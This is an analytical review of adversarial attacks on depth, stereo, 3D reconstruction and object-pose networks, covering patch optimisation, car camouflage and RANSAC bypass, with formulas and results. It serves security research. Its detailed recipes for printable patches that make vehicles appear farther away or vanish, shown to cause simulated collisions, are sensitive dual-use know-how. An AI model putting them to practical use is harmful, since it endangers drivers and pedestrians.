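An attacker who can edit the image data can use the gradient of the depth estimate to find which pixels to change, without knowing which cues the network uses. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, limited the change to 0.02 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five of 255 brightness levels. Within that limit, they could make a whole street scene, or only its vehicles, appear 10% closer. They could also remove a vehicle in the middle of the road from the predicted scene while preserving the rest, or make the prediction match a different scene.

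The first of these changes is hard to catch from the image alone, because a street in which everything was 10% smaller and 10% closer would produce the same picture. The vehicle deleted from the depth map is easier to catch, at least in principle, because it is still visible in the image to a person and perhaps to a separate object detector.

These results show how finely an attacker can control the output. The attacks changed the whole image digitally, so the results do not establish that someone standing beside the road could do the same.

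### How to optimise a patch for printing

Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, describe their work as the first physical attack on monocular depth estimation. They wanted a printed pattern that the network would place at a chosen depth $d_t$, either 3 m or 150 m, wherever the pattern really was. The optimisation repeats three steps:

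1. Take an image from the KITTI training set and paste the current patch P into it after a random transformation $T_\theta$, which imitates what a camera does to a printed sheet.
2. Run the image through the depth network F and compare the estimated depth in the region $R_\theta$ that the patch covers with $d_t$.
3. Trace the error back through the network and the transformation to the pixels of the patch, and adjust those pixels. The weights of the network stay fixed.

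Yamanaka and colleagues went through 22,600 images 40 times in this way. The quantity that they minimised was

$$L = \sum_{(i,j)\in R_\theta} \bigl|d_t - F_{ij}(I +_{R_\theta} T_\theta(P))\bigr| \;+\; \alpha L_{\mathrm{NPS}} \;+\; \beta L_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $I +_{R_\theta} T_\theta(P)$ is the image with the transformed patch written over the region, and α and β set the weight of two terms that concern printing.

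The random transformation simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting. It rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, varied its size in the image, and moved each corner of the square by up to a tenth of the square's side length to imitate an oblique view. It also shifted brightness by up to 0.05, scaled contrast by a factor of 0.9 to 1.1, and added noise.

The second term, the non-printability score, deals with the limits of ink. For each pixel of the patch it measures the distance to the nearest colour that a printer can produce,

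$$L_{\mathrm{NPS}} = \sum_{i,j}\,\min_{c\in C}\,\lVert p_{ij} - c\rVert_1 ,$$

with C as the set of printable colours. Without it the optimiser might settle on a vivid colour that comes out of the printer as something duller and no longer works. The third term, total variation, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because the camera tends to blur or distort fine detail.

Yamanaka and colleagues' patches strongly affected one of the two networks tested, a model by Guo and colleagues. It returned roughly the intended depth at the patch, both on altered images and in front of a real camera, and the printed patch still worked when turned by 15 degrees. The other network, by Lee and colleagues, was more resistant. The printed patch designed to look 150 m away had almost no effect on it near the bottom of the image but worked better near the top. This fits van Dijk and de Croon's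 finding that a network can use an object's vertical position in the image to estimate its distance. If a network associates low positions with short distances, a patch near the bottom has to counteract that cue to appear 150 m away.

A patch optimised on both networks together could fool both in altered images, though it worked less well on Lee and colleagues' model than a patch made for that model alone. A patch made only for Lee and colleagues' model had little effect on the other network, even though it looked much like the joint patch, so an attacker cannot judge a patch by eye. For the printed patches, Yamanaka and colleagues give photographs and depth maps but no error in metres, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how large or reliable the effect is.

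### Why early patches changed depth mainly where they lay

The loss is summed only over pixels that the patch covers. Changing the depth of the bumper beside the patch would not lower the loss, so the optimisation did not favour patterns that did this. Yamanaka and colleagues wanted the errors to stay around the patch, unlike those from an earlier attack on optical flow, which disturbed the whole image.

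They also examined how far a change in the patch region could reach. For each pixel q of the depth map they computed

$$H_q = \Bigl|\sum_{p\in R_\theta}\sum_{k} \frac{\partial D_q}{\partial I_{p,k}}\Bigr| ,$$

which adds up the sensitivity of $D_q$, the estimated depth at q, to every pixel p and colour channel k in the region. The values were high close to the region and matched the area where the depth really changed under attack. The formula adds the sensitivities before it takes the absolute value, however, so positive and negative ones can cancel. Strictly, H measures what happens if somebody brightens the whole region evenly. A pattern of light and dark areas could reach further than the map suggests.

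A second analysis hints that a patch can affect depth estimates outside the area it covers. Without a patch, the network's depth estimate for the region depended on a wide area of the image around it. With the patch, the activity that led to the estimate was concentrated on the patch. Because depth estimates normally depend on a wide area, a patch on a car door can in principle influence the estimate for the roof, provided that the optimisation objective rewards this.

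Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, use a loss that covers the whole target car. Under the patch, the penalty is the square of the error e, the gap between the estimated and intended depth on a scale from 0 to 1. On the rest of the car, it is exp(|e|). The exponential is steeper, with a slope of 1.65 against 1.0 for the square at an error of 0.5, and 1.1 against 0.2 at an error of 0.1. The optimiser therefore keeps reducing the error on the uncovered parts of the car even when they are already close to the target.

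Zhao and colleagues also optimised the position and outline of the patch. An ordinary mask, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, has no useful gradient, so they gave it soft edges that the optimiser can slide and tilt. They compared their method with three earlier patches on Monodepth2, a successor to MonoDepth: the one by Yamanaka and colleagues, the 2022 StylePatch, and APARATE, a 2023 patch built to affect a larger part of the target. They pasted each patch onto images of cars, covering about one ninth of the car.

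| Patch | Mean depth error on the car | Share of the car affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yamanaka and colleagues | 1.45 m | 44% |
| StylePatch | 7.19 m | 83% |
| APARATE | 16.68 m | 96% |
| Zhao and colleagues, loss under the patch only | 7.34 m | 95% |
| Zhao and colleagues, loss outside the patch only | 17.72 m | 98% |
| Zhao and colleagues, full loss, fixed rectangle | 16.53 m | 98% |
| Zhao and colleagues, full method | 19.18 m | 98% |

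The paper's abstract reports 18 m for the full method. The shape of the patch matters little, despite the paper's title. Rectangles, free quadrilaterals and circles all gave between 19.18 and 19.27 m when the attack aimed to make the car look farther away, and optimising position and shape together added less than 3 m to the result for a fixed rectangle. Most of the gain comes from including the uncovered parts of the car in the loss.

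The first row is not a fair measure of progress since 2020. Zhao and colleagues pasted finished patches that Yamanaka and colleagues had optimised for other networks into scenes for Monodepth2. Part of the low score is probably because the patches transferred poorly. The last column also uses a low threshold, counting a pixel as affected once its value has moved by 0.01.

Measuring error in metres makes attacks that push a car away look stronger than attacks that pull it closer. Monodepth2 predicts disparity, which is inversely proportional to depth, so cutting the disparity by 70% multiplies the depth by 3.3, but raising it by 70% only divides the depth by 1.7. In one example by Zhao and colleagues, the network estimated an unaltered car's average depth as 6.77 m. The patch that pushed the car away produced an error of 19.17 m, while the patch that pulled it closer reduced the estimate to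 5.05 m, a change of less than 2 m. The larger error is still more worrying for a driver, because a car 7 m ahead would appear to be about 26 m ahead. A third variant made the car's estimated depth match that of the scene behind it, with average errors between 9.5 and 11.7 m.

### A patch that passes for a picture

An abstract pattern on the back of a car attracts attention. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *SAAM*, start from an ordinary picture instead, such as a painting that could hang in a room, and add a limited disturbance to it:

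$$P = N + \delta, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where N is the natural picture. After each step the method pulls δ back inside the limit, so the result keeps looking like the original. On a common similarity index, where 1 means identical, the finished patches scored 0.91 to 0.93 against the original picture. How visible the disturbance is depends on ε, and here the paper contradicts itself. Its text gives ε as 0.3, about 77 of 255 brightness levels, and its table of settings gives 0.03, about 8 levels.

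Guesmi and colleagues pasted the patches into images from NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes recorded with a depth camera, and tested four networks. A patch that covered 0.7% of the image caused a mean depth error of 57% on DiverseDepth and 53% on Monodepth2, and 41% and 43% on the more recent MIMDepth and GLPDepth. Patches that covered 5% of the image caused errors between 47% and 62%. When the patch was designed to make the network place it at the far end of the room, the error on DiverseDepth was 60%.

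The "60% depth error" and the "99% ratio of the affected region" are less dramatic than they sound because of how they are defined. The error is the average difference between the depth maps with and without the patch, not divided by the true distance. The percentage seems to refer to the range of the depth map, so it does not mean that an object at 10 m appears at 16 m. Guesmi and colleagues average both measures only over the area that the patch covers, so a ratio of 99% means that nearly all of the patch itself has a false depth. It does not show that the effect spreads to the rest of an object, as the effect of Zhao and colleagues' patches does.

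All of these tests used digitally altered images. Guesmi and colleagues write that anyone could easily print their patch, but a printed copy might lose much of its effect. In their tests, the error was only 0.25 after mild JPEG compression (quality 90) or with a small amount of added noise, against 0.58 in their main comparison. Printing a picture and photographing it again changes the image in similar ways.

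### A photograph on a wall

A picture on a wall can mislead a depth network even if nobody has optimised it to do so. For example, a camera with the same focal length of 700 pixels might be 1.5 m above the floor, facing a photograph of a car on a wall 3 m away. If the wheels in the photograph are 1.2 m above the floor, 0.3 m below the camera, they appear 70 pixels below the horizon. A network that treats the wheels as touching the ground will place the car at 1.5 × 700 / 70 = 15 m. The foot of the wall appears 350 pixels below the horizon, which gives the correct 3 m. The network has to identify which of these two edges belongs to the surface it is measuring.

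If the photograph fills the whole view, the image shows neither the frame nor the foot of the wall. It is then identical to an image of the real street, so the network should answer 15 m. Training cannot remove this error without making the network wrong about real streets. If the frame and the wall are visible, a network could learn that flat rectangles on walls are usually pictures. People recognise this without effort, but how well a given network does so has to be measured.

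Guesmi and colleagues compared their disguised patch, which caused an error of 0.58, with a patch of random noise, which caused an error of only 0.01. Unlike random noise, the painting used as a disguise may depict a scene such as a landscape, so some of the error they attribute to the optimised disturbance, δ, could come from the painting itself. The natural control is the same painting, at the same size and in the same place, without δ. If that caused an error of 0.5, the disturbance would account for very little of the 0.58.

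This doubt applies less to the patches by Yamanaka and colleagues. They are abstract patterns, and similar-looking patterns had different effects on the same network, which would be odd if the network were simply estimating the depth of a scene shown in the patch.

The difference between an optimised patch and a photograph matters little to an attacker, except that a photograph is easier to produce. A manufacturer, however, needs a different remedy for each. Retraining might teach a network to ignore an optimised pattern, but distinguishing a full-frame photograph from the scene it shows requires a second viewpoint or another sensor.

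### Depth from a shared backbone

Many newer depth models add a small module to a large network, called a foundation model or backbone, that others have already trained on broad image data. The module turns the backbone's features into depth. An attacker who can disturb the backbone may not need to know anything about the module.

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) tried this on DINOv2, a widely used backbone. DINOv2 divides an image into small squares and computes, for each square, how much weight to give every other one. These weights are called attention. The attack changes the image so that the attention in the last layer overlaps as little as possible with the attention for the original image. It requires the backbone's parameters, which are public, but not the true depth or the depth module.

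With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the root mean square error on the NYU-Depth v2 indoor images rose from 0.49 to 1.50 m for a small version of DINOv2 and from 0.46 to 1.35 m for a larger one. A conventional attack that worked directly on the depth output raised the errors to 2.60 and 2.74 m, respectively. The larger network did worse under the conventional attack, so size alone did not protect it. Errors of this order are serious indoors, where a robot often has less than 3 m of free space in front of it.

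Attacking the attention damaged depth estimates more than attacking the backbone's final features, which raised the error to 1.44 and 1.07 m. Silva and colleagues suggest that depth depends on relations between parts of the image, and that disrupting the attention damages these relations most. The same kind of attack also ruined segmentation, the labelling of each pixel with an object class. A robot that computes depth and object classes from one backbone could therefore lose both at once, so checking one against the other would give less protection than it seems to.

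These are digital changes to the whole image, like those of Wong and colleagues five years earlier, and the attacker has full access to the backbone. Silva and colleagues tested transfer to other models only for matching images with text, not for depth, and the effect was small. Their results show that features from large-scale training are not robust to tiny deliberate changes, but not whether a printed pattern could do the same to a depth model built on DINOv2.

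### From a wrong depth to a wrong manoeuvre

The most concrete result with printed patches comes from Zhao and colleagues, who fixed them to a real car 7 m in front of a camera. They chose 7 m because it is a typical braking distance at 25 miles per hour. The estimated depth was wrong by more than 7 m, whether the patch was meant to make the car seem farther away or to blend it into the background. Strong light washed out the pattern and weakened the attack, and they expect rain, snow and poor visibility to weaken it too. The patches could change how far away the car seemed but could hardly shift its apparent position sideways.

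No vehicle drove or braked in this test. If one had approached the parked car at 25 miles per hour (about 11 m per second), set to brake at an estimated distance of 7 m, a constant error of 7 m would have delayed braking until the moment of impact. But a constant error is a strong assumption. During the optimisation, Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the car in the image by a factor of two, which corresponds to an approach from 14 m to 7 m. For a vehicle coming from 60 m away, the patch would first appear much smaller, perhaps too small to have any effect, and the estimated distance would be roughly correct. The vehicle's software might then reject a car that suddenly jumps back by 7 m, if it tracks objects from frame to frame rather than treating each frame separately. The test-time filters and adversarial training proposed in later work could reduce the error further, but would lose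 some accuracy.

An attack that makes an object appear too close needs less time to do harm than one that makes it appear too far away. If a patch beside the road appears to be 3 m away for half a second, a cautious vehicle may brake hard, and the car behind may hit it. Yamanaka and colleagues used a printed patch to produce a depth estimate that was too close, but their test also lacked a vehicle that could react to it.

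These experiments indicate that printed patches can make a single-image network badly misjudge the distance to a car in a stationary test. To establish how dangerous the patches are, someone would have to drive towards one with the depth estimate controlling the brakes, record the error at every distance, and repeat the test with a plain photograph of the same size for comparison.

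## Attacks on depth and structure from several images

A photograph of a street can fool a network that estimates depth from a single image. Two calibrated cameras should show that the photograph is flat, because the disparity of a matched point gives its depth regardless of what the object is.

*Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2020) sets out when this argument holds. The surface must look the same from both cameras, which rules out mirrors. It must also be visible to both cameras and have texture distinctive enough to match. Under these conditions, stereo requires no learning. Stereo networks learn from data to fill in regions where the conditions fail, such as a blank wall or a strip of road hidden from one camera. A network that uses the evidence in its two images should therefore withstand small changes to them, at least on textured surfaces.

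### Different noise for each camera

Wong and colleagues tested this on three stereo networks with KITTI 2015, a set of 200 stereo pairs from driving scenes with LiDAR measurements of the true disparity. They held back 40 pairs for evaluation and shrank the images to 256 × 640 pixels to save computation. The networks match the two images in different ways. AANet calculates the correlation between left and right features, and DeepPruner searches for similar patches. PSMNet only stacks the two sets of features and relies on later layers to match them.

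The white-box attack follows the gradient of the disparity error for each image separately and changes no pixel value by more than ε, where values range from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of wrong pixels, meaning those whose disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%.

| Network | No attack | One step, ε = 0.002 | One step, ε = 0.02 | 40 steps, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
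| AANet | 1.3% | 4.2% | 42.1% | about 87% |
| DeepPruner | 1.2% | 5.9% | 59.9% | 100% |
| PSMNet | 3.3% | 38.1% | 97.3% | 100% |

The smaller limit is about half of one brightness level out of 255, and the larger is about five levels. Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect. Altering only one of the two images still pushed the error above 90% on PSMNet and DeepPruner.

At the smaller limit, most of the damage was in the sky, foliage and other areas that are hard to match even without an attack. With 40 steps at the larger limit, the attack also corrupted textured areas, where simple matching would have given the right answer. Cars and people often kept their outlines in the disparity map but had the wrong disparity.

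Wong and colleagues conclude that the attacked network does not use evidence available to it. The images still contain that evidence, since a change of five brightness levels hardly affects the match between two patches whose light and dark areas differ by fifty. But the networks compare learned features, and the noise may have altered those so much that the correct match no longer stands out. The fault would then lie in the layers that extract features, while the later layers make reasonable use of corrupted input. Running a classical matcher on the same altered images would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiments cover only networks. The two networks that match explicitly resisted the attack better than PSMNet, although the sample is small and the three networks also differ in other ways.

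Noise made for one network also affected the others, to varying degrees. The next table gives the share of wrong pixels for the 40-step attack at the larger limit.

| Noise made for | Tested on PSMNet | Tested on DeepPruner | Tested on AANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 100% | 13.7% | 8.5% |
| DeepPruner | 31.2% | 100% | 5.8% |
| AANet | 48.1% | 22.3% | about 87% |

AANet was the hardest network to attack with noise made for other networks, yet noise made for AANet transferred best. On the older KITTI 2012 set, noise made for PSMNet did, so the ranking depends on the data. Single-step noise often transferred better than 40-step noise, probably because the longer search fits the noise more closely to one network. An attacker without access to the network might therefore do better with single-step noise.

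Wong and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on a mixture of clean and altered images. PSMNet's error under the original single-step noise fell from 97.3% to 2.7%. New noise calculated against the retrained networks produced errors of 13.8% in PSMNet and 21.4% in DeepPruner. Error on clean images rose by at most about 0.4 percentage points. They suggest that stereo avoids the usual loss of accuracy because the images determine the depth wherever matching works. The new noise also came from a single-step attack. On the original AANet, 40 steps caused twice as much error as one, so a determined attacker could probably push PSMNet's error above 13.8%.

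All of these results are digital, and Wong and colleagues call the attacks infeasible in practice. The attacker needs full access to the network and about 30 seconds of computation for each stereo pair. The attack is also hard to reproduce physically because it gives each camera its own noise. An ordinary print on a surface appears in both images at positions that correspond to its true depth, so the correct match remains.

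### A pattern with several good matches

An attacker can leave the correct match alone and add others that look equally good. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, describe this with a matching cost C(x, d), which is low when pixel x in the left image resembles pixel x − d in the right one. For a pattern that repeats every s pixels,

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

for every whole number n. The tiled wall described earlier is one such pattern. For a stereo camera with fB = 350, a pattern 10 m away that repeats every 10 pixels has a true disparity of 35 pixels. Matches at 25 and 45 pixels are just as good, so the surface can appear to be 14 m or 7.8 m away.

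The relative error is the same at every distance. A pattern that repeats every w metres has a period of s = fw/Z pixels, which shrinks with distance just as the disparity does. The possible depths are

$$Z_n = \frac{fB}{d + ns} = \frac{Z}{1 + nw/B}.$$

With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.5 m, the pattern in the example repeats every 14.3 cm. A matching error of one period makes the estimated distance 1.4 or 0.78 times the true distance, whether the robot is 10 m or 30 m away. If the baseline is a whole multiple of the period, as it is for a period of 12.5 cm, one of the false matches has zero disparity and the surface appears infinitely far away. An attacker who knows the camera's baseline could choose such a period.

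A repeated pattern on a board may not fool a stereo network, because the board's edges have only one good match. Xing and colleagues found that plain repetition hardly worked on a board of limited size, but that adding regular gaps between the repeated tiles made the attack much more effective. They tested the patterns on RAFT-Stereo, a network that refines its disparity estimate over many steps, by placing them digitally in KITTI scenes at a true depth of 7 m.

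| Layout of the pattern | Estimated depth (true depth 7 m) |
|---|---|
| Tiles without gaps | 7.1 m |
| Horizontal gaps | 7.2 m |
| Vertical gaps | 12.7 m |
| Grid of both | 14.1 m |

The difference between the two middle rows makes sense if the vertical gaps run from top to bottom, as the name suggests. A stereo matcher searches along a row of pixels, so only gaps that interrupt that pixel row create more places where it can find a wrong match. The formula does not explain why tiles without gaps failed, since they also repeat along the pixel row. The gaps may make the repetition more prominent than the edges of the board. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out the theory.

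The full method, DepthVanish, optimises the gaps as part of the tile, aiming for zero disparity everywhere on the patch. One extra term in the objective penalises the entropy of each pixel value E in the tile, −E log E − (1 − E) log(1 − E), which pushes the value towards 0 or 1. Another penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the black and white pixels merge into clear shapes. The finished tile repeats five times across and four times down on a patch of 0.89 m by 1.26 m, the area of nine A3 sheets. The attack was much weaker without the entropy term, which supports the idea that sharp gaps matter.

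Xing and colleagues scored the patch by the share of pixels that appeared several times farther away than they were. In digital tests on KITTI, the patch scored 55% on PSMNet, 97% on DeepPruner and 92% on STTR, a transformer network. Noise from *Stereopagnosia*, which wasn't designed to be used as a patch, scored between 2% and 5% when pasted in as one. A low score doesn't always mean the network was unaffected. A simpler patch with a fixed grid scored only 3% on PSMNet but caused an average disparity error of 48 pixels.

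In one physical test, Xing and colleagues photographed a printed patch with a phone from two positions 30 cm apart. The networks placed the patch farther away than the board behind it, but the errors were smaller than in the digital tests. Xing and colleagues attribute this to changing light and imprecise camera positions. They then tried patches made for five different networks on an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial stereo camera. All of them disturbed its depth maps without further adaptation, and a patch still did so when rotated or moved to other distances. They report these results as depth maps rather than errors in metres, so the test shows that the attack works on a real device but not how large the camera's errors were. They did not test any defences.

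This transfer to an unfamiliar device fits the geometric explanation, because a pattern with several good matches is ambiguous for any method that relies on matching. More viewpoints do not always remove the ambiguity. Bratulić and colleagues tested VGGT, the network that computes cameras and depth from many images at once, on scenes with identical objects arranged in a circle. VGGT succeeded when uneven lighting made the objects distinguishable, but like classical methods, it failed when the lighting was also symmetric.

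### Hiding a car from two cameras

A patch covers only part of an object and may be out of sight from the side. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, instead optimise a camouflage texture for the whole surface of a car. Each round of the optimisation has four steps:

1. Take a stereo pair from KITTI that contains a car, and use a 3D object detector to estimate the car's pose and size.
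2. Calculate from the camera calibration where each camera is relative to the car.
3. Render a 3D car model with the current texture once for each camera, and insert it into the two images in place of the original car.
4. Run the stereo network and trace the error in the depth map back to the texture.

Earlier stereo attacks placed the same flat patch in both images, shifted sideways. A car's appearance differs between two cameras by more than a sideways shift, because its bonnet and windscreen are at different depths and each camera sees a slightly different side. To test how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues optimised a texture using the left camera's viewpoint for both images. It changed the estimated depth of only 2% of the car's pixels, compared with 57% for the full method, so a second camera does protect against an attacker who doesn't account for its viewpoint.

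Most earlier hiding attacks pushed the object's depth towards infinity, which leaves a conspicuous car-shaped hole in the depth map. Zhao and colleagues wanted the car to merge into its surroundings. They extract the depth of a strip around the car, divide the car into an upper and a lower region, and minimise

$$L = \bigl(d_{\text{car}}^{\text{up}} - d_{\text{bg}}^{\text{up}}\bigr)^2 + \bigl(d_{\text{car}}^{\text{low}} - d_{\text{bg}}^{\text{low}}\bigr)^2,$$

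where each d is an average depth and "bg" stands for the background next to that region. The lower part of the car takes on the depth of the nearby road and the upper part that of the more distant scene. Two further terms keep the colours printable and the texture smooth.

The paper's main measure, the hiding error, is the share of the car's pixels whose depth differs from the adjacent background by more than a threshold. In the driving simulator CARLA, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 for an ordinary car across five stereo networks. Earlier stereo patches lowered it to between 0.41 and 0.61, and the new texture lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.08. For RAFT-Stereo, the hiding error fell by 70 percentage points, although only 57% of the car's pixels changed depth. This is possible if the texture also altered the estimated depth of the background, in which case the measure partly reflects changes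 around the car.

Zhao and colleagues also connected the perception output to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. When the car ahead was ordinary, the simulated vehicle slowed down and changed lane. When the car ahead was camouflaged, the simulated vehicle collided in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 4% to 17% for the earlier patches. This goes further than the patch tests on single-image networks, in which no vehicle reacted to the false depth. But Zhao and colleagues selected the simulated scenes, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a real vehicle would crash.

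"Full-scale" in the paper's title means that the texture covers the whole car. The physical test used a 3D-printed model at a scale of 1:30, about 15 cm long, and 300 stereo pairs from two phones. The hiding error was between 0.07 and 0.10, against 0.40 to 0.56 for a plain model. This confirms that the texture still works after being printed and photographed, but it is weaker evidence for a real car, because wrapping several metres of bodywork accurately is harder. To represent a real car, the test would also have to reduce the distance and the baseline by a factor of 30, so a baseline of 0.5 m would become 1.7 cm.

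### Noise that agrees across many views

Networks such as VGGT combine many images, so an attacker might expect to need a change that works on all of them together. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, trained a second network to produce such changes. It takes all the images of a scene and returns noise for each one in a single pass. The training objective is to pull VGGT's reconstructed 3D points towards the origin of the coordinate system, by minimising their average distance from it:

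$$L = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} \lVert p\rVert_2 .$$

The objective also limits how visible the noise is. The altered images differ from the originals by about 8 of 255 brightness levels on average, judging by the reported signal-to-noise ratio of 29.8 dB.

The generator's layers exchange information between the views. When Song and colleagues removed this exchange, the attack became weaker as the number of images grew, and with 32 images VGGT recovered a fragmented but recognisable scene. VGGT's attention layers combine evidence from all the views, so uncoordinated errors can partly cancel. A plain average is simpler than what VGGT computes, but it illustrates the effect. If the noise in each of 32 images shifts the estimate of a point by 1 m in a random direction, the average shift is about 0.18 m. If all the shifts point the same way, it remains 1 m.

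Song and colleagues also tried a universal perturbation, which adds the same noise to every image. This does not make the altered views consistent with each other, because the fixed pattern falls on different parts of the scene as the camera moves. They compared the point clouds from altered and unaltered images by Chamfer distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud are from the nearest points of the other. For eight views of everyday objects, the distance was 0.67 with either the universal perturbation or random noise, and 2.01 with the generator. Optimising the noise for each scene in 20 steps gave 1.96 but took 25 to 200 seconds per scene, while the generator took at most half a second.

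It is hard to judge from these distances how much the attack would harm a robot. The objective rewards shrinking the point cloud, but a cloud that shrinks evenly keeps its shape. Since VGGT's scale is arbitrary, software that rescales the output would undo that shrinkage. The published reconstructions look badly degraded, so the attack does more than shrink the cloud, but the distances do not separate shrinkage from other damage.

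VGGT's depth maps and camera poses also became much worse, although the generator had trained only on the error in the 3D points. Song and colleagues attribute this to the shared backbone, because VGGT derives all of these outputs from its features. Bratulić and colleagues found that disabling only four of VGGT's 384 attention heads, the units that link parts of the images to one another, substantially damaged its geometry. It is not known whether the noise acts through those heads.

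Because VGGT's depth, pose and 3D point estimates have a common origin, one disturbance can corrupt all three. This weakens an obvious safeguard for a robot, which is to combine the estimated depth and pose and compare the result with the 3D points that VGGT predicts directly. Agreement between them would not be independent confirmation that they are correct. The experiments compare each output with its clean version, so they do not show whether the false outputs are still consistent with one another. If they are not, the safeguard could expose this particular attack, though an attacker who knew about the check could train the generator to pass it.

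### Scenes made of Gaussians

The attack on VGGT is digital only, and so is *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which targets a related family of networks. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids (3D Gaussians), which software can render from new viewpoints. Feed-forward versions predict the ellipsoids from a few images in one pass. *AdvSplat* attacks three of these feed-forward networks, each with two input images: DepthSplat, which requires the camera poses, and NoPoSplat and AnySplat, which do not.

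With full access to the models and changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the attacks severely degraded the renderings. On indoor scenes, DepthSplat's signal-to-noise ratio fell from 21.1 to 6.8 dB, so its mean squared error grew about 27-fold. NoPoSplat's ratio fell from 22.5 to 8.8 dB and AnySplat's from 18.9 to 10.2 dB.

Noise made for one model lowered another model's signal-to-noise ratio by no more than about 1 dB, much less than a direct attack did. Qiao and colleagues therefore also developed black-box attacks that repeatedly submit altered images and observe the renderings. To reduce the number of values to search, these attacks change only the 9 lowest of the 64 frequency components in each 8 × 8 pixel block. They raised DepthSplat's perceptual error from 0.23 to 0.58, where 0 means no difference from the true image. Attacks with full access to the model raised it to 0.59.

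The attack still takes considerable computation. One version tests 40 random changes in both directions at each of 10,000 steps, or 800,000 renderings for one pair of images. That may be feasible for someone who prepares images in advance and puts them online, the scenario Qiao and colleagues consider, but a moving robot would have left the scene long before the search finished.

Image quality also measures geometry only indirectly. The attack drastically changed the colours and opacities of the ellipsoids, which can ruin a rendering even where their positions are correct. In the two models that work without known camera poses, the attack sometimes shifted the scene's whole coordinate system, so the model rendered the view from a substantially different place than the one requested. This failure matters more for a robot, which could misjudge its own position and the distances around it if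 it planned its path in such a reconstruction.

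## Attacks on the estimated pose of objects and people

A robot arm can fail because of a distance error that would hardly affect a car. Suppose an object 10 cm wide stands 1 m from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels. It spans 600 × 0.1 / 1 = 60 pixels. If an attack shrinks the measured width by 3 pixels, the calculated distance becomes 600 × 0.1 / 57 = 1.053 m, an error of 5.3 cm. A gripper that comes down from above would close around the far edge of the object instead of its middle, and would probably miss it or knock it over.

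The same 3 pixels do much less harm if they shift the whole object sideways in the image. At 1 m that corresponds to 3 × 1 / 600 m, or 5 mm. For an object of width W at distance Z, a small error Δw in the measured width and a sideways shift Δu cause errors of about

$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2\,\Delta w}{f\,W}, \qquad \Delta X = \frac{Z\,\Delta u}{f}.$$

The same pixel error causes a larger error in an object's estimated distance than in its estimated sideways position. The ratio of the two is Z/W, where Z is the object's distance and W is its width, so it is 10 for an object ten times as far away as it is wide. An attacker who can move image points by only a few pixels can therefore cause the largest position error by changing the object's apparent size, especially if the object is small or far away.

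### Direct regression and the two-stage route

In direct regression, a network predicts the object's rotation and translation from the image. The two-stage method uses keypoints and PnP as described earlier, usually with RANSAC. A variant predicts the point on the object's surface that each of the object's pixels shows, then passes all the pairs of pixels and surface points to the solver.

Two-stage methods allow a check that direct regression does not. Once the solver has a pose, software can project the object's stored keypoints into the image and measure the gap between them and the detected ones. A large gap means that something is wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation*, point out that two-stage methods have another advantage, because RANSAC has no usable gradient and an attacker therefore cannot trace a pose error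 back through it to the pixels. They conclude that white-box attacks on these methods are impossible.

That conclusion goes too far, because the attacker can leave RANSAC out of the calculation. It is enough to choose a false pose (R*, t*), work out where the keypoints would appear if the object really had that pose,

$$p_i^{*} = \pi\bigl(K(R^{*}P_i + t^{*})\bigr),$$

and change the image until the network places its keypoints there. The keypoint network does have a gradient. If the attack succeeds completely, the solver returns the false pose and the check finds no gap at all.

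### How U6DA gets past RANSAC

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach, which they call U6DA. Both routes have to find the object in the image before they can estimate its pose, so the attack targets that shared task:

1. Train a substitute network to mark which pixels belong to the object. Zhang and colleagues used UNet, a standard network for this purpose.
2. Compute an attention map, which shows the image regions that most influence the substitute's output.
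3. Shift this map by 110 to 160 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The images measure 640 × 480 pixels.
4. Adjust the image in five small steps so that its attention map comes as close as possible to the shifted one. No pixel may change by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels.

The attacker uses a substitute model and never the pose network itself. But the substitute learned from images in LINEMOD, the same dataset of 13 household objects used to test the pose networks, so the attacker still needs pictures of the target objects with their outlines marked.

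The table gives the share of correct poses on LINEMOD. A pose counts as correct if the points of the object's 3D model are displaced by less than 10% of the object's diameter on average. For a cube with 10 cm sides, the limit is 1.7 cm, so the 5.3 cm error in the grasp example would count as a failure.

| Network | Input and route | No attack | U6DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDR-Net | colour, direct | 93.7% | 0.4% |
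| CDPN | colour, surface points then PnP | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| PVNet | colour, keypoints then PnP | 85.3% | 18.6% |
| FFB6D | colour and depth | 99.8% | 89.5% |
| PVN3D | colour and depth | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| DenseFusion | colour and depth | 95.3% | 94.8% |

RANSAC did little to protect the two-stage networks because it removes only keypoints that are inconsistent with the others. Suppose the object in the grasp example has eight keypoints. If an attack moves three of them 30 pixels in different directions, RANSAC finds the pose that fits the other five and discards the three. If the attack moves all eight 30 pixels to the right, a pose 5 cm to the right fits them all to within about 2 pixels, so RANSAC keeps them all and nothing in the keypoints indicates a problem.

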